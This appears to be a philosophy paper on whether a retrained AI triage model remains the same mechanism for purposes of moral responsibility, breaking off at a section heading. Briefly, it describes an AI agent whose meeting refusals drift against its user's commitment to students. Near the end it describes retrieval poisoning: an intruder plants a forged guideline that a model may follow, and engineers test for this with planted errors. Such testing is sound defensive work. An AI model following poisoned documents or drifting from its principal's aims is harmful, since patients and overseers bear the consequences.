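*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act* (Ferrario, 2026) applies the criterion to the triage system. The new fairness constraints and counterfactual explanations alter the system's trustworthiness profile, and the overnight retraining probably reflects a fall in its trustworthiness level. Ferrario concludes that it is no longer the same system, which supports the clinicians, unless the contracts provided for these changes in advance and the level function is robust to the drop in accuracy.

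If accuracy stayed stable, as the case is described, the level may not have fallen, and the verdict depends mainly on the profile. Whether the profile changed is less clear than Ferrario suggests. A contract sets out what a system must achieve, and a provider can often achieve it in several ways. To keep false positives below a limit, for instance, the provider could prepare the training data differently or adjust the model's outputs afterwards. If the original contracts already limited disparities between age groups, the new constraints may only be a different way of meeting that commitment, in which case that part of the profile has not changed. If the contracts did not mention age, the constraints probably add a commitment.

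Whether the system remained the same could therefore depend on what the provider wrote before the outbreak, and a vague enough contract would let it count as the same system after almost any change. Ferrario recognises that vague requirements give companies room to avoid reassessment, and recommends standard ways of reporting commitments and levels.

### From performance to reasons

Ferrario's criterion is about artifacts, not moral responsibility. One can apply it to guidance control by replacing performance with responsiveness. Two versions of a component are then the same kind of mechanism if and only if they have the same role in the decision and respond to the same reasons in the same pattern. Ferrario does not propose this application of the functional view.

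Suppose two triage models have different designs, but both raise a patient's priority as breathing gets worse, give weight to chest pain even in young patients, and ignore how well the patient is dressed. On this view they are the same mechanism, even if they occasionally assign different priorities to a borderline patient. This test is looser than requiring the same response to every input, because it allows differences that don't reflect a difference in the reasons the models respond to.

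Fischer and Ravizza's own remarks give this view some support. Russell (2002) quotes them in *John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza Responsibility and Control* as denying that sameness of kind must go "down to microdetails". They also say that their way of telling mechanisms apart doesn't require the agent to know everything about a mechanism's inner workings. So a clinician could have the same mechanism after an update without understanding what had changed inside it.

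But Russell also quotes their description of a mechanism as "the way the action comes about", which suggests that the process matters as well as the responses. Two components could give exactly the same responses even if one works out a patient's priority from the symptoms and the other looks it up in an enormous table of stored answers. An operational principle, in Carrara and Vermaas's sense, would distinguish them, but Ferrario's criterion might not. Ferrario imagines two parcel-sorting machines that use different deep learning models and may differ in accuracy, reliability and safety. They count as identical sorting robots because their overall levels are equal, though the warehouse's managers find this difficult to accept.

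The version for guidance control works better than the original in one respect. Ferrario's level depends on a system's surroundings as well as on the system, so if different patients start arriving and a frozen model's accuracy falls far enough, the system stops persisting even though nobody has changed it. For guidance control it is still the same mechanism, because its responses to reasons have not changed. The people who took responsibility for it in January still have the mechanism they accepted, though they may discover that it never responded to some of the reasons these patients present.

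### Equal scores can hide changed responses

The easiest way to check whether two versions do a job equally well is to compare their scores. Suppose each answers 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases correctly, and let *b* be the number that both get wrong. Each version then makes 100 − *b* errors that the other avoids. With only two possible answers, the versions disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong, so they disagree on 200 − 2*b* cases.

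If they make the same 100 errors, they never disagree. If their errors are independent, one would expect them to share about 10 and disagree on about 180 cases. If they share none, they disagree on 200:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 800 | 100 |
| **Old version wrong** | 100 | 0 |

Like a low rate of disagreement, an unchanged score can hide a large change within one group. Suppose 150 of the 1,000 patients are older people with breathing problems. The old version could get all 150 right, while the new version makes all 100 of its errors among them and gets only 50 right. The new version would then resemble Todd and Tognazzini's Tony, who has a blind spot for one person's pain. Equal scores would lead a certifier to treat the two versions as the same mechanism, although the new one may have stopped responding to a very important reason.

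A profile with separate commitments for different groups could expose the change, but combining them into a single level could hide it again. Ferrario recommends a single level because small deviations in any one commitment could otherwise trigger needless alerts. A temporary decline in one dimension could be tolerable if the others remained high. Ferrario compares the single level to the star ratings that condense many car safety checks into one judgment.

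That may be sensible for a regulator deciding whether to repeat an expensive assessment, but it is harder to defend as a test of responsibility. If the component no longer treats an older patient's breathlessness as a reason for priority, greater reliability or clearer explanations do not restore that response.

### An improvement also ends the mechanism

Ferrario's criterion requires a system's level to stay the same, so a system stops persisting if its level rises or falls. In another of Ferrario's examples, two hospitals buy copies of a tool that detects small bone fractures in X-rays. One hospital retrains its copy often, on varied and carefully chosen data. The other retrains its copy rarely and without proper checks, and Ferrario concludes that this copy stops persisting. But if careful retraining raised the first copy's level above its starting point, that copy stopped persisting too.

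Applied to guidance control, the requirement would penalise providers for fixing faults. If a provider taught a component to recognise a reason it had been missing, the result would be a new mechanism for which nobody had yet taken responsibility, whereas leaving the fault alone would preserve the old mechanism and everyone's acceptance of responsibility for it. Human learning does not seem to work like this. A nurse who learns to recognise an unusual sign of a heart attack has become better at triage, and nobody would expect the nurse to take responsibility for their judgment again.

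Requiring the new version to be *at least as good* as the old one would avoid the penalty, but it would not define sameness, because sameness must hold in both directions. If the new version is better, it meets the requirement, but the old version is not at least as good as the new one.

### A mechanism that cannot lose its responsiveness

To assess control, on Fischer's account, the theorist first identifies the mechanism that actually operated, then asks how it would have behaved in other circumstances. The functional view reverses this order, because one has to know how a mechanism would behave in other circumstances before one can tell which mechanism it is. This is circular, because receptivity is defined by what happens in cases where the same kind of mechanism operates, and the functional view uses receptivity to define what counts as the same kind.

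Engineers can avoid this circularity by testing one frozen version of the component and defining a kind by its pattern of responses. Other versions belong to that kind if they show the same pattern.

Another consequence of the functional view is harder for its defenders to avoid. If a mechanism's identity depends on its pattern of responses, the mechanism stops existing when it loses that pattern. If an update left the triage component unable to recognise chest pain as a reason for priority, clinicians would naturally say that the update had damaged the system. On the functional view, however, the update would have replaced one mechanism with a worse one, so no single mechanism would have lost its responsiveness to chest pain.

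This could affect who has to answer for the component. If it is the same mechanism in a damaged state, the people who took responsibility for it are still responsible for a mechanism of that kind, and others can ask why they let it deteriorate. If it is a new mechanism, they can reply that they only accepted the old one, which no longer exists. They may still have to answer for installing the update, but the worse the damage, the more easily they can disown the mechanism.

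In *A new logic of technical malfunction*, Jespersen and Carrara (2013) raise a similar puzzle about simpler tools by asking whether a corkscrew that fails to uncork bottles is still a corkscrew. They think the answer depends on whether "malfunctioning" is a subsective or a privative modifier. "Skilful" is subsective, since a skilful surgeon is a surgeon, and "fake" is privative, since a fake diamond is not a diamond. If a mechanism's responsiveness defines it, "unresponsive" must be privative, like "fake". People who talk about repairing a broken system treat "broken" as subsective.

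It is also disputed whether software can malfunction at all. In *On malfunctioning software*, Floridi distinguishes dysfunction, in which an artifact fails to do what it should, from misfunction, in which it may do what it should but at least occasionally also has unwanted effects. He argues that software as a type, rather than as a particular installed copy, can misfunction in a limited sense but cannot dysfunction.

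de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, examine an argument that software failures not caused by hardware are always design errors. If that were right, there would be no damaged triage software, only badly designed versions of it, and software engineers would have wider responsibilities than the makers of other artifacts. They show that the argument rests on two presuppositions, one of which they call "complete control". If this means that the creators settle everything the software does, it fits trained components poorly, since developers choose the data and the training method but do not choose each weight.

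### Three repairs and their costs

A defender of the functional view could replace exact equality with *tolerance bands*. The certifier would divide the performance scale at fixed points and count versions in the same band as the same mechanism. The bands have to be fixed because a rule that counted any two versions within a few points of each other as the same mechanism would again fail to be transitive.

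Fixed bands give too much weight to their boundaries. In Ferrario's toy example, a fall from 89 to 70 per cent leaves the system the same, but a rise from 89 to 90 ends it. With a single minimum standard instead, improvements above it would no longer end the system. Bands also miss changes that leave overall accuracy the same, since two versions that are both right in 900 of 1,000 cases always fall in the same band.

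Bands allow a mechanism to get somewhat worse without ceasing to exist. Coates and Swenson, who extend Fischer and Ravizza's account to degrees of responsibility, argue that an agent's control depends on how the mechanism would respond in other possible circumstances, and they connect a high degree of control with responses in circumstances similar to the actual ones. Suppose a component misses a patient's breathlessness. The people acting through it plausibly have more control if it would have detected slightly worse breathlessness than if it would have responded only to a near-total collapse. A certifier could then say that an update had weakened a mechanism within its band, though an update that took the mechanism out of the band would still end it.

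Another repair is for the certifier to specify the pattern by type of reason, with a separate standard for each type that matters, such as breathlessness, chest pain and signs of infection. If the certifier lists breathlessness in older patients as its own type, the version that is right about only 50 of 150 of them fails, whatever its overall score.

Todd and Tognazzini consider a related idea about people, that anyone who can recognise one reason of a given type can recognise them all. They find it appealing because if a friend admits that breaking a promise to Jim was wrong but claims not to see why breaking one to Jill matters, the friend is probably being obstinate. Todd and Tognazzini reject the idea as a solution to their problem because Tony could be blind to a whole type, such as every reason to do with pain, and still respond to all the others, although a list of types that included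 pain would identify his blindness.

A trained model doesn't give a certifier the same grounds for generalising from Jim to Jill. It may recognise breathlessness in younger patients and miss it in older ones, so good results on some cases of a type are weaker evidence about the rest. Dividing the types more finely helps, but it leaves fewer test cases for each type. If a certifier spreads 1,000 cases evenly over 40 types, each type gets 25, and one error changes its score by four percentage points. If every case becomes its own type and the certifier allows no change in any of them, the test requires complete agreement, and the functional view becomes something like the strict view.

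The remaining repair is to define the component's function independently of its responsiveness. The mechanism is then whatever uses certain records to sort incoming patients by urgency, perhaps by a certain operational principle. It can do this well or badly, as a broken corkscrew can still be a corkscrew. The theorist can therefore follow Fischer's order, first identifying the mechanism and then testing its responsiveness. The mechanism can also improve or be damaged while remaining the same mechanism.

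However, this makes the kind broad, and as usual with broad kinds, the January tests may no longer apply even if the mechanism remains the same. In the triage case, the provider could be right that the system is "the same" and still have to show, for each important type of reason, that the retrained component responds as the certified one did.

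## The wide view: the mechanism includes the people and processes that retrain the component

The wide view counts the people who retrain the component, and the procedures they follow, as part of the mechanism as well as the component itself, whereas the strict and functional views place the mechanism inside the component. People usually decide when to retrain a triage model, often because patients have changed or something has gone wrong. They also choose the data and decide whether to install the result. On the wide view, retraining is therefore something the mechanism does, much as revising a belief is part of a person's practical reasoning, and an update need not replace the mechanism.

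### Retraining as an operation of the mechanism

This view builds on the claim by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven that autonomous systems can be part of the mechanisms through which people act. They allow any number of models and devices between a person and the final effect, and they don't require the person in control to be close to that effect in space or time. They also hold that if the world changed enough to alter its users' moral reasons, the mechanism would have to accommodate the new reasons. They don't apply this requirement to retraining, but retraining is an obvious way for a system with a trained component to meet it.

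Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, count the people, the vehicles, the roads and the surrounding legal and political institutions as parts of a driving system. They want every part to respond to reasons as far as possible. In an example from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful control if planners gave it a separate lane. The whole system would then respond to the cyclists' safety without any change to the car.

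*Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2024) comes closest in this literature to treating retraining as part of control. It distinguishes two kinds of updating. In *explicit distal updating*, someone at a distance deliberately changes the car or the driver, as when a manufacturer sends out new software or a regulator requires extra training. In *implicit proximal updating*, the car or the driver learns on the road, for instance by keeping a longer distance after nearly hitting a vehicle that braked. Accidents also prompt manufacturers and the public to demand changes. Calvert and colleagues regard both kinds of updating as ways to increase human control, but they don't ask whether the mechanism stays the same. The wide view adds the claim that the process of updating is part of what persists.

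On the wide view, a mechanism can improve and remain the same mechanism, whereas a test that requires constant performance would treat the improvement as its end. Retraining lets the people who maintain a model correct it using what they have learned since it was approved, which they can't do if the model is frozen at approval. If control consists in responding to reasons, it would be odd for these people to lose control because they retrained the model in response to reasons.

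### Holding the parameters fixed or the learning process fixed

The best argument for the wide view is about counterfactuals. The test for responsiveness varies the reasons while keeping the mechanism the same. For a frozen component, that can simply mean keeping the same parameters. But if a component learns in use, different circumstances would have given it different parameters.

Let *x* be the information about a patient, *D* the records from which the component has learned, and *L* the learning process, which turns records into parameters. The actual output is *f*(*x*, *L*(*D*)). If *x*′ and *D*′ are what the patient's information and the records would have been in the imagined case, there are two ways to run the test:

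- with the parameters fixed, the output is *f*(*x*′, *L*(*D*));
- with the learning process fixed, it is *f*(*x*′, *L*(*D*′)).

Suppose a component gives patients with a dry cough high priority if more than 10 per cent of the last 200 such patients became seriously ill within hours. It recalculates the rate every night. Only 6 of the last 200 became seriously ill, so the next patient with a dry cough gets low priority. Would the component have given that patient high priority if a new infection had been making 20 per cent of such patients seriously ill?

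Suppose the infection had been present for all 200 patients, but the next patient had looked the same on arrival. If we hold the parameters fixed, the component still uses a rate of 3 per cent and gives the patient low priority, so it fails the test. If we instead hold the learning process fixed, the records would have shown about 40 serious cases in 200, and the component would have given the patient high priority.

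Both calculations are correct, but for different mechanisms. The argument for the second is that people let a component learn so that it can pick up facts that can't be found in any single patient's information. When the reason is in the patient's own information, as breathlessness is, the two tests normally agree, because changing one new patient's symptoms doesn't change the earlier records.

This does not prove that the learning process is the mechanism, since someone who identifies the mechanism with the parameters will prefer the first test. The result of the second test also depends on how long the reason has been different. If the infection had affected only the last *n* patients with a cough, the expected number of serious cases would be 0.2*n* + 0.03(200 − *n*), or 6 + 0.17*n*. This passes 20 when *n* reaches 83. At ten such patients a day, the component would change its answer after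 about nine days. If the infection had arrived this morning, the component would assign low priority in both tests.

Some limit on the delay is necessary. A man brought up to despise foreigners might have recognised their pain as a reason if he had grown up in a kinder family, but that hardly shows that his present way of deciding recognises it. If we could vary a mechanism's whole history of learning, almost any mechanism would count as responsive to almost any reason. A defender of the wide view could require a process to respond to a reason soon enough for the purpose. A delay of nine days might be tolerable in a year-long epidemic but not in a two-week one.

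A learning process can also introduce errors. Suppose high priority leads to early treatment, which cuts serious illness among patients with a cough from 20 to 5 per cent. The recorded rate would eventually fall below 10 per cent, and the component would withdraw the priority that had been protecting them. A frozen version that gave these patients high priority would keep doing so. The learning process therefore needs testing as much as the parameters do.

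### Near and distant reasons

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio rank human reasons by how closely they influence a system's behaviour. A driver's intention to steer right is a near, or proximal, reason. The plan to get home safely is more distant, or distal, and a society's traffic norms are more distant still. Distant reasons tend to be more complex, and they affect behaviour through nearer ones. Companies and states can have such reasons too, so they can be among a system's controllers.

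They apply the scale to a fatal crash in 2016, in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry that its sensors had failed to recognise. The car was responsive to near reasons, since it would have slowed if the driver had braked. But the driver also intended to arrive safely, and the car wasn't designed to serve that intention when he failed to take over, for instance by slowing gradually and stopping in the emergency lane.

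In triage, a nurse's wish to move one patient up the queue is a near reason, and the hospital's aim of saving as many years of life as possible is a distant one. Information about a single patient seldom reveals the hospital's aims, which influence the component mainly through the people who choose its training data and targets. The system responds to these aims if those people would have trained it differently had the aims been different, and varying the inputs to a frozen model can't show whether they would have.

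Learning in use doesn't automatically serve distant reasons. Calvert and colleagues warn that engineers give self-learning vehicles narrow technical objectives, such as a minimum accuracy in detecting objects, and that a vehicle can meet these while acting against what people want. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with an AI agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. Each refusal of a meeting is sensible, because the slot is taken or the topic is minor. But over a week, most of the refusals go to students, who tend to ask at short notice and whom the research leader is committed to mentoring.

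Baum and colleagues propose that the person in charge set out a *normative agenda* in advance, which covers the agent's purposes and limits, the considerations it should weigh, and the conditions for referring a matter to a human. After each run, the person inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. Training is one of several ways to make the agent follow it. If the wide view applies here, the mechanism is the whole cycle, and revising the agenda after poor results is part of how the mechanism operates.

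### Whose reasons an update should serve

A supplier may retrain a triage model to reduce complaints, while the hospital wants shorter queues and the clinicians want explanations they can give families. An update can respond well to one of these reasons and badly to the others.

Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, distinguishes motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which are facts that count in favour of an action. Someone who wrongly believes it will rain has a motivating reason to take an umbrella but no normative one. Veluwenkamp argues that systems must track normative reasons, because people under hypnosis or with an addiction act on motivating reasons but lack control. By this standard, retraining that only follows the keepers' wishes isn't enough. If a supplier lowers the priority of older patients because it mistakenly believes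 that treatment rarely helps them, the update follows the supplier's beliefs rather than the patients' needs.

Veluwenkamp also points out that on many consequentialist theories, a reason such as saving lives is a reason for everyone. We can therefore know that a system tracks this reason without knowing whose reason it is tracking, or who is responsible for what the system does. Baum and colleagues reply by tying the relevant reasons to roles. The research leader's reason to make time for students is hers because she supervises them. Applied to triage, this suggests that an update should mainly serve the hospital's reasons as a provider of care, since the decisions are the hospital's. The supplier's commercial reasons might affect how it organises the work, but they shouldn't affect who sees a doctor first.

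Agreement on whose reasons count might not settle which update to install. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that weighing reasons against each other doesn't always favour a single option. One version of a triage model might save more years of life while another treats age groups more equally, and neither has to be better overall. Installing either could then be a reasonable response, so the keepers could not choose between them on responsiveness alone.

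### A mechanism that survives harmful changes

If everyone who influences a component belongs to the mechanism, it is hard to see what could ever end the mechanism. Calvert and colleagues describe how Tesla, at the end of 2020, began allowing video games to run on the central screen while a car was moving. Tesla said the games were only for passengers, but nothing stopped drivers from playing them. In late 2021 the US road-safety regulator opened an investigation covering more than half a million cars, and within about a week Tesla had locked the games in moving cars. If the mechanism included Tesla, the regulator and the press, it was the same one throughout. The transfer premise would then be true of every journey, including those on which drivers were playing games, so it would not help us tell whether the cars were under control.

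Defenders of the wide view can accept that the same mechanism sometimes works badly, so a supplier can't disown a bad update as the product of a new mechanism. This is an advantage over the simplest functional view, on which serious damage replaces the mechanism. Defenders can also say that a harmful change isn't always a loss of control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who makes an unlawful attack by knowingly using a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war. The weapon does what she wants, in line with her reasons, and she is culpable for the attack. A supplier that deliberately retrained a triage model to favour wealthy patients would be in a similar position.

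Defenders of the wide view still have to say which people and processes belong to the mechanism. The most promising boundary is a procedure with named people who may change the component, agreed sources of data, and checks that a new version must pass. Updates that follow the procedure would preserve the mechanism, but changes that bypass it, such as an intruder's tampering with the weights, would not. This resembles Fischer and Ravizza's distinction between ordinary practical reasoning and reasoning from inputs that a manipulator has implanted. However, the original question then applies to the procedure itself. If the supplier halves its testing team or drops one of the checks, someone has to decide whether the procedure is still the same, and could again give either the strict or the functional answer.

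### Slow correction and fast decisions

A component can rank a patient in a second, while the people who maintain it may need weeks to notice and correct a fault. In the cough example, about 90 patients arrive during the nine days before the component changes its answer. All of them get low priority, including about 18 who become seriously ill. Guidance control is about particular actions, so the eventual correction doesn't make those 90 decisions responsive, even if it shows that the hospital had a responsive policy.

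Mecacci and Santoni de Sio allow for delay. In their example, a vehicle on Mars carries out an instruction from Earth about 14 minutes late, and the delay doesn't affect which reasons are nearer and which are more distant on their scale. That is right, but an instruction to steer away from a crater is useless if the vehicle will reach it in five minutes.

The best reply is that organisations can prepare for fast decisions. The agenda that Baum and colleagues propose can include an instruction to refer a case to a human when the agent is uncertain or the case is unfamiliar. Calvert and colleagues recommend a safety buffer, such as extra time for a driver to take over, which matters because drivers need between 2 and 26 seconds. A triage system could send patients with unusual coughs to a nurse from the first day of an outbreak. Its decisions would then be responsive because of arrangements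 already in place when each patient arrived. This is a good reason to include the nurse on duty in the mechanism, but a weaker reason to include next month's training run.

### Whether a hospital and its supplier form one mechanism

Fischer and Ravizza wrote about a mechanism that belongs to one agent, but a hospital and its supplier are separate organisations with different interests, and each may be unaware of what the other has done to the component. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that pilots have to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and that responsibility for an accident sometimes traces back to those people. Their example shows how responsibility can pass between people who do different jobs, but people can share responsibility without sharing a mechanism for deciding.

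One reply is to apply the test of responsiveness to the connection between the supplier and the hospital. They form one mechanism for triage to the extent that the supplier would retrain the model differently if the hospital's reasons were different, and that clinicians learn enough about the changes to use the output properly. A contract could secure both conditions. If a supplier trains one model on pooled data from twelve hospitals and ignores individual hospitals' requests, a single hospital's reasons make little difference to the retraining, and the case for one mechanism is weak.

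The same test applies to certifiers. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, treats certification as a form of distant human control, which suggests that the certifier belongs to the mechanism too. That is plausible if the certifier hears about problems and can demand changes, but not if they approve the system once and never hear about it again, because they then cannot respond to anything that happens later.

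### The verdict on the triage case

On the wide view, the provider has a good case that the mechanism stayed the same if nightly retraining on the hospital's data was already part of the arrangement in January. The outbreak brought new reasons, and the mechanism responded to them through retraining. The new fairness constraints look like a response to a distant reason, the equal treatment of age groups. If the provider devised the retraining procedure only during the outbreak, the mechanism probably changed when the provider adopted the procedure and then stayed the same through the later nights of training.

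The changes by the hospital's engineers are harder to classify. The engineers used an interface built for the purpose, so they weren't intruders, but the provider didn't directly oversee them. Unless the engineers and the provider followed a common procedure, two separate processes were altering one component. Neither group responded in time to the clinicians' need for explanations they could use with families, because only a later chart review revealed the fault.

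Even if the mechanism stayed the same, the certificate may not cover June's decisions. The pre-market tests showed the system performed stably, but nothing in the case suggests that anyone tested how the provider and the engineers would choose, check and withdraw updates. If those activities are part of the mechanism, the examiners tested only part of it. The clinicians would then be right to ask for a full reassessment, which would have to include the retraining process, even though they would be wrong to call it a different mechanism.

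## The ownership view: someone must have taken responsibility for the changed component

On the ownership view, a person has guidance control through a changed component only if they have taken responsibility for the kind of mechanism that now includes it. The provider and the clinicians in the triage case could agree that the same mechanism had sorted patients throughout, and still disagree about who had taken responsibility for it as changed. Fischer and Ravizza developed the ownership condition for individual people. Applying it to a trained component extends it, as does applying it to hospitals and software companies.

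### How people make a mechanism their own

Fischer and Ravizza (2012), in *Taking Responsibility*, describe moral responsibility as historical, because a responsible person must have gone through a process of taking responsibility. According to Fischer, this requires the person to believe that their choices have effects in the world and that they are a fair target for attitudes such as resentment, and both beliefs must be based on evidence.

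A sailor who knows his rudder is broken fails the first condition because he doesn't regard the boat's direction as up to him. Phil, a character invented by the philosopher Alfred Mele, fails the second because he is convinced that moral responsibility is a useful myth, though he still makes choices and cares about other people. The third condition excludes people whose belief in their own influence comes from a delusion.

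Taylor (2016), in *Remixed Responsibility*, describes taking responsibility in this sense as a set of standing beliefs, so it is different from announcing that one is responsible. In one of Fischer and Ravizza's examples of how people come to hold these beliefs, a small boy at a party tears open the birthday girl's presents. The adults know he isn't yet fully responsible, but they show indignation because this is how children learn to see themselves as accountable. By the same standard, a manager who had no idea what a triage model could do would not take ownership of it by signing a deployment form.

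In *Precis of My Way* (Fischer, 2010), "mechanism" means roughly a "way" of acting. Someone who accepts ordinary deliberation as their way of deciding therefore owns next week's decisions too, even without knowing what they will be.

Accepting responsibility for a mechanism in January would also cover a decision made in June if the mechanism were of the same kind, so the ownership view still needs a way to tell kinds apart. But the evidence condition limits how broad an accepted kind can be. A hospital director might sincerely accept responsibility for "whatever software the emergency department uses", yet have evidence only about the software the department uses now.

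### Implanted mechanisms

The ownership condition is Fischer and Ravizza's answer to cases in which someone acts from a responsive mechanism that another person has secretly installed. In one such case, Mary has always supported a woman's right to choose abortion, but a surgeon secretly implants preferences that make her oppose it. The new preferences respond to reasons, because Mary would support abortion if she recognised a good reason to. Fischer and Ravizza still think she is not responsible for her choices at first, because she has not yet taken responsibility for the mechanism that produces them.

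Their other example is Judith, a peaceful woman in whom scientists implant a very strong urge to hit a friend she is meeting for coffee. She would resist the urge if that were the only way to prevent a nuclear catastrophe, so it is not literally irresistible. Michael Bratman concluded that Judith is culpable if she gives in. Fischer and Ravizza find this too severe because she had always abhorred violence and never agreed to the change.

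Both women could become responsible later, perhaps even soon after the operation. They might do so by finding out what the surgeon or the scientists did and accepting the new mechanism. A hospital whose supplier improves a model without telling anyone is in a similar position to Mary. The component may respond to reasons better than before, but the hospital doesn't yet own it. If the supplier then explained the change and the hospital accepted it on good evidence, the hospital would come to own the component without any further change to it. The strict, functional and wide views don't make control depend on this kind of acceptance.

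A difficulty for Fischer and Ravizza is that Mary never stopped believing that her choices make a difference or that other people may fairly praise and blame her. From her point of view, the evidence for these beliefs hasn't changed. Fischer and Ravizza therefore have to say that her earlier acceptance of responsibility covered ordinary practical reasoning, and that reasoning from implanted preferences is a different kind. Their verdict on Mary depends on this distinction, but they admit they have no developed theory of what separates one kind from another.

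Seth Shabo raises a related point about small interventions. Fischer and Ravizza set aside the case of a neuroscientist who alters a few neurotransmitters that play no part in the agent's deliberation. Shabo accepts this but thinks they should also have considered manipulation that affects the deliberation without changing its outcome. Retraining could easily do this. The January and June models might both give a patient low priority, but because of different combinations of symptoms. If that difference makes the mechanism foreign, the hospital loses ownership of a decision that the model it accepted would also have produced. Fischer and Ravizza could reply that small differences in processing leave the kind of mechanism intact, but they don't say how small the differences must be.

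The slowness of a change can't be what makes the resulting mechanism someone's own. Fischer and Ravizza contrast Judith with Fred, the agoraphobic man who misses his daughter's wedding. Fred may not be responsible for developing the phobia, but they assume that it developed in a way that makes the resulting mechanism his. A component that learns a little from each patient seems more like Fred than Judith. But Fischer and Ravizza also point out, in their 1998 book, that continuous manipulation could give someone a continuous and intelligible life.

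### Self-directed and imposed changes

Mele's contrast between Chuck and Sally better shows what might matter. De Marco and Cyr begin *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* with this pair. Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was much younger, he enjoyed torturing animals but had misgivings, and he deliberately hardened himself until the misgivings were gone. Sally was kind and gentle until manipulators gave her values like Chuck's while she slept. The two may now have much the same values and act on them with the same enthusiasm, but Chuck seems responsible for what he does and Sally doesn't.

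On what De Marco and Cyr call bypassing views, part of the difference is that the change in Sally bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life, so she had no chance to assess the new values before they took effect. Manipulator-focused views instead emphasise that another agent produced the change. These views have trouble with cases where a natural force produces the same change. If an electrical storm had rewritten Sally's values, she would seem no more responsible than if an agent had done it.

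The bypassing view is more useful for continual learning, which often involves no manipulator. Suppose a triage model learns a bad rule from an unusual run of patients. Nobody tampered with the model, but the people answerable for it could still object that the change bypassed them, because they had no chance to examine the rule before it affected patients.

But several people or organisations might answer for what a component does, and a change may bypass some of them and not others. When a provider selects the data, trains a new version overnight and approves it in the morning, the change is self-directed for the provider, as Chuck's was, but imposed, as Sally's was, on a nurse who uses the model on the next shift without having heard about it. Whether retraining preserves ownership therefore has to be decided separately for each person or organisation.

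David Zimmerman argues that if responsibility depends on history, Fischer needs a substantive condition on how a person's values were formed. For a trained component, a similar condition might require the hospital to know where the training data came from and how the developer chose the targets. In *A Reply to Pereboom, Zimmerman and Smith*, Fischer (2006) declines to add such a condition. He writes that responsibility depends on how people play the cards they are dealt, and that they don't need to have made the cards or to own the factory. How someone's values were formed bears on whether they are blameworthy, which is a further question.

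Applied to AI, this suggests that a hospital can own a model that somebody else trained on data the hospital never saw. Demanding more would be unreasonable, since no hospital could inspect all of a large model's training data. It also suggests that the hospital can object if someone changes the model after the hospital has adopted it, just as a card player who didn't make the cards can object if someone swaps two of them after the betting has started.

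Fischer seems to have moved towards this distinction. Derk Pereboom's argument uses four versions of a story in which Professor Plum kills Mrs White. Each version traces the killing to a different cause, and two involve manipulation by neuroscientists. In 2006 Fischer held Plum responsible in all four, though not necessarily blameworthy. Pereboom's *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* describes a later reply in which Fischer treats the two manipulation cases differently. Plum is responsible if the neuroscientists intervened only at the beginning of his life, as part of his initial design, but not if their intervention is direct and immediate, because then the mechanism is not his own. The later position fits a changing component better, since it allows a hospital to own a model that its developer designed and still deny that it owns the developer's later changes.

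### Deliberating on manipulated information

People can also manipulate a decision by changing the information behind it. Suppose someone falsifies the figures on a hospital manager's screen, and the manager thinks carefully and closes the wrong ward. The manager still seems responsible for the decision, because it came from the manager's own reasoning, which would have led to a different choice if the figures had been different.

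This is awkward for Fischer and Ravizza, who hold that practical reasoning is of a different kind when someone has implanted crucial inputs by direct manipulation. If every false input changed the mechanism, any successful liar would deprive the victim of ownership. Fischer's reply to Zimmerman suggests that false inputs needn't change the mechanism, because he says there that guidance control doesn't require control of the inputs to practical reasoning. Fischer can therefore accept that the manager is responsible for closing the ward, but much less blameworthy because of the deception, or not blameworthy at all.

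The two remarks are compatible if it matters how the person was manipulated. The manager could have checked the false figures against another report, so accepting them still depended on the manager's judgment. Mary had no such opportunity, because the surgeon changed the preferences she would have used to judge the change. On this reading, an input becomes part of the mechanism when it determines how the person handles other inputs and the person has had no fair chance to examine it.

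### Inputs to a component and changes in it

The same difficulty arises for AI systems that take more than one sort of input. Suppose a hospital uses a language model for triage. Let θ be its weights, *s* its standing instructions, *d* the documents it retrieves, *m* its stored notes from earlier sessions and *x* the information about the current patient. The output is then *f*(θ, *s*, *d*, *m*, *x*). This formula allows more than one way of dividing the mechanism from its input. An engineer may call θ the model and everything else its input, but one could just as well treat θ and *s* together as the mechanism and *d*, *m* and *x* as its input.

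Where engineers store a change is a poor guide to its importance. Suppose one hospital instructs a model to treat breathlessness as less urgent in older patients with chronic lung disease. Another hospital fine-tunes the same model on several thousand examples that follow this rule, and the two systems give the same answers. It would be odd if the first hospital still owned its mechanism and the second didn't, just because the first keeps the rule in a text file and the second keeps it in the weights.

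It makes more sense to ask how many decisions a change governs and whether the people who answer for the system can examine it:

| What changes | Decisions affected | What people can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's information | That patient's | The record |
| Retrieved document | Any for which the system finds it | The text, if the system logs its sources |
| Stored memory | Potentially all later ones | The notes, though these may build up unread |
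| Standing instructions | Potentially all | The text, before it takes effect |
| Weights, through fine-tuning | Potentially all | The training data and test results, but seldom the learned rule itself |

A patient's record is an input. Standing instructions are closer to part of the mechanism, because they determine how the model treats every record. Stored memory can be either. A note that a particular patient is allergic to penicillin is an input, but a note that "patients who arrive by taxi are rarely urgent" would work as a new rule, perhaps one that nobody had approved.

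Retrieved documents can carry manipulated information too. Suppose an intruder puts a forged treatment guideline into the hospital's database. If the model compares it with other guidelines and usually sets it aside when they conflict, the forgery is like the false figures on the manager's screen. But if the model follows any document that looks official, whoever writes the documents can decide how it treats patients. Engineers could find out which by planting documents with known errors, so ownership of a system that retrieves documents should rest partly on such tests.

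Fine-tuning doesn't always differ in kind from these other changes, but it is generally harder to take responsibility for. A clinician can read a new instruction and object to it before it takes effect. After fine-tuning, people have to infer what the model has learned from its behaviour, and the training may have changed responses on matters the training examples didn't cover. Instructions can also have unexpected effects, so both kinds of change need testing, though fine-tuning normally needs more.

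### Accepting future versions in advance

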